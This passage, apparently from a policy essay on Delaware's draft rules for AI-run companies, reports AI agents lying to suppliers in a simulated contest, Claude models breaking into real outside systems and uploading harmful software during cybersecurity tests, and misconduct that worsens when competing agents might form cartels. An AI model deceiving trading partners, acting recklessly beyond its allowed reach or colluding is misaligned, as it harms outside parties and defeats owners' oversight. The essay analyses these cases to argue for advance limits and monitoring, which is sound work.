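The models in the July contest knew that they were in a simulation, according to Retail Systems. Perhaps they treated lying as part of a game, like bluffing in poker, and would be honest with a real supplier. That defence works only if an agent can tell a simulation from a real business and is honest in the real one.

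Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September 2026 make this doubtful. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public site that programmers use. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

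The models were doing security exercises, so their behaviour doesn't directly predict what an agent selling software repairs would do. But these incidents, like the one at Hugging Face, support the practical side of Suleyman's worry.

They also expose a weakness in a law that relies on the owner's ability to stop the agent. Anthropic could presumably have shut its models down at any moment, but it was mistaken about what they could reach. Mendwell, the invented owner of the repair company Patchline, could truthfully swear that it has an off switch and still be wrong about what its agent can reach. Stopping the agent also would not undo what it had already done. Harmful software it had put on a public site would stay there, and a stolen file would remain on somebody else's computer.

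Limits set in advance would help more. Patchline's bank could refuse payments above a certain size, and Patchline's agent could work on a network that connects only to approved sites. An outside expert could check that these limits hold before trading starts. The draft requires none of this, but the committee could make it a condition of admission. The agents in Anthropic's four cases didn't hide what they did, which is mildly encouraging for the draft's record-keeping rules, though the Hugging Face incident shows that other agents may be less open.

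### What kind of trial does the evidence support?

The failures at the shop and the café are a good argument for supervised trials. A simulated vending machine would not have exposed problems such as a forgotten staff handbook or a kitchen without a stove, and the mistakes at the two real businesses cost only thousands of dollars. People could also overrule these agents easily. For example, Seymour Cash cancelled the onion contract as soon as an employee explained the law.

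Andon Labs calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" in its Y Combinator profile, but its own staff have had to keep stepping in. In Luna's case, they noticed a problem that the agent had missed for months. The company's doubts are more convincing for a future with thousands of fast-moving businesses, which no team of people could follow closely.

Andon Labs' trials are weaker support for Delaware's liability shield because an existing company signed the lease, employed the workers and paid for the losses under ordinary law. Most of what the public now knows about AI shopkeepers came from trials run this way, and the workers had a solvent employer throughout.

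Delaware's trial would also need to watch how AICs treat one another. Retail Systems notes that misconduct was worse when agents competed with rivals than when an agent ran a machine alone. A committee that judged each company separately could miss a cartel between two of them, because each one's prices might look reasonable. The draft already requires owners to keep their agents' messages, so an official could compare those of AICs that sell the same thing.
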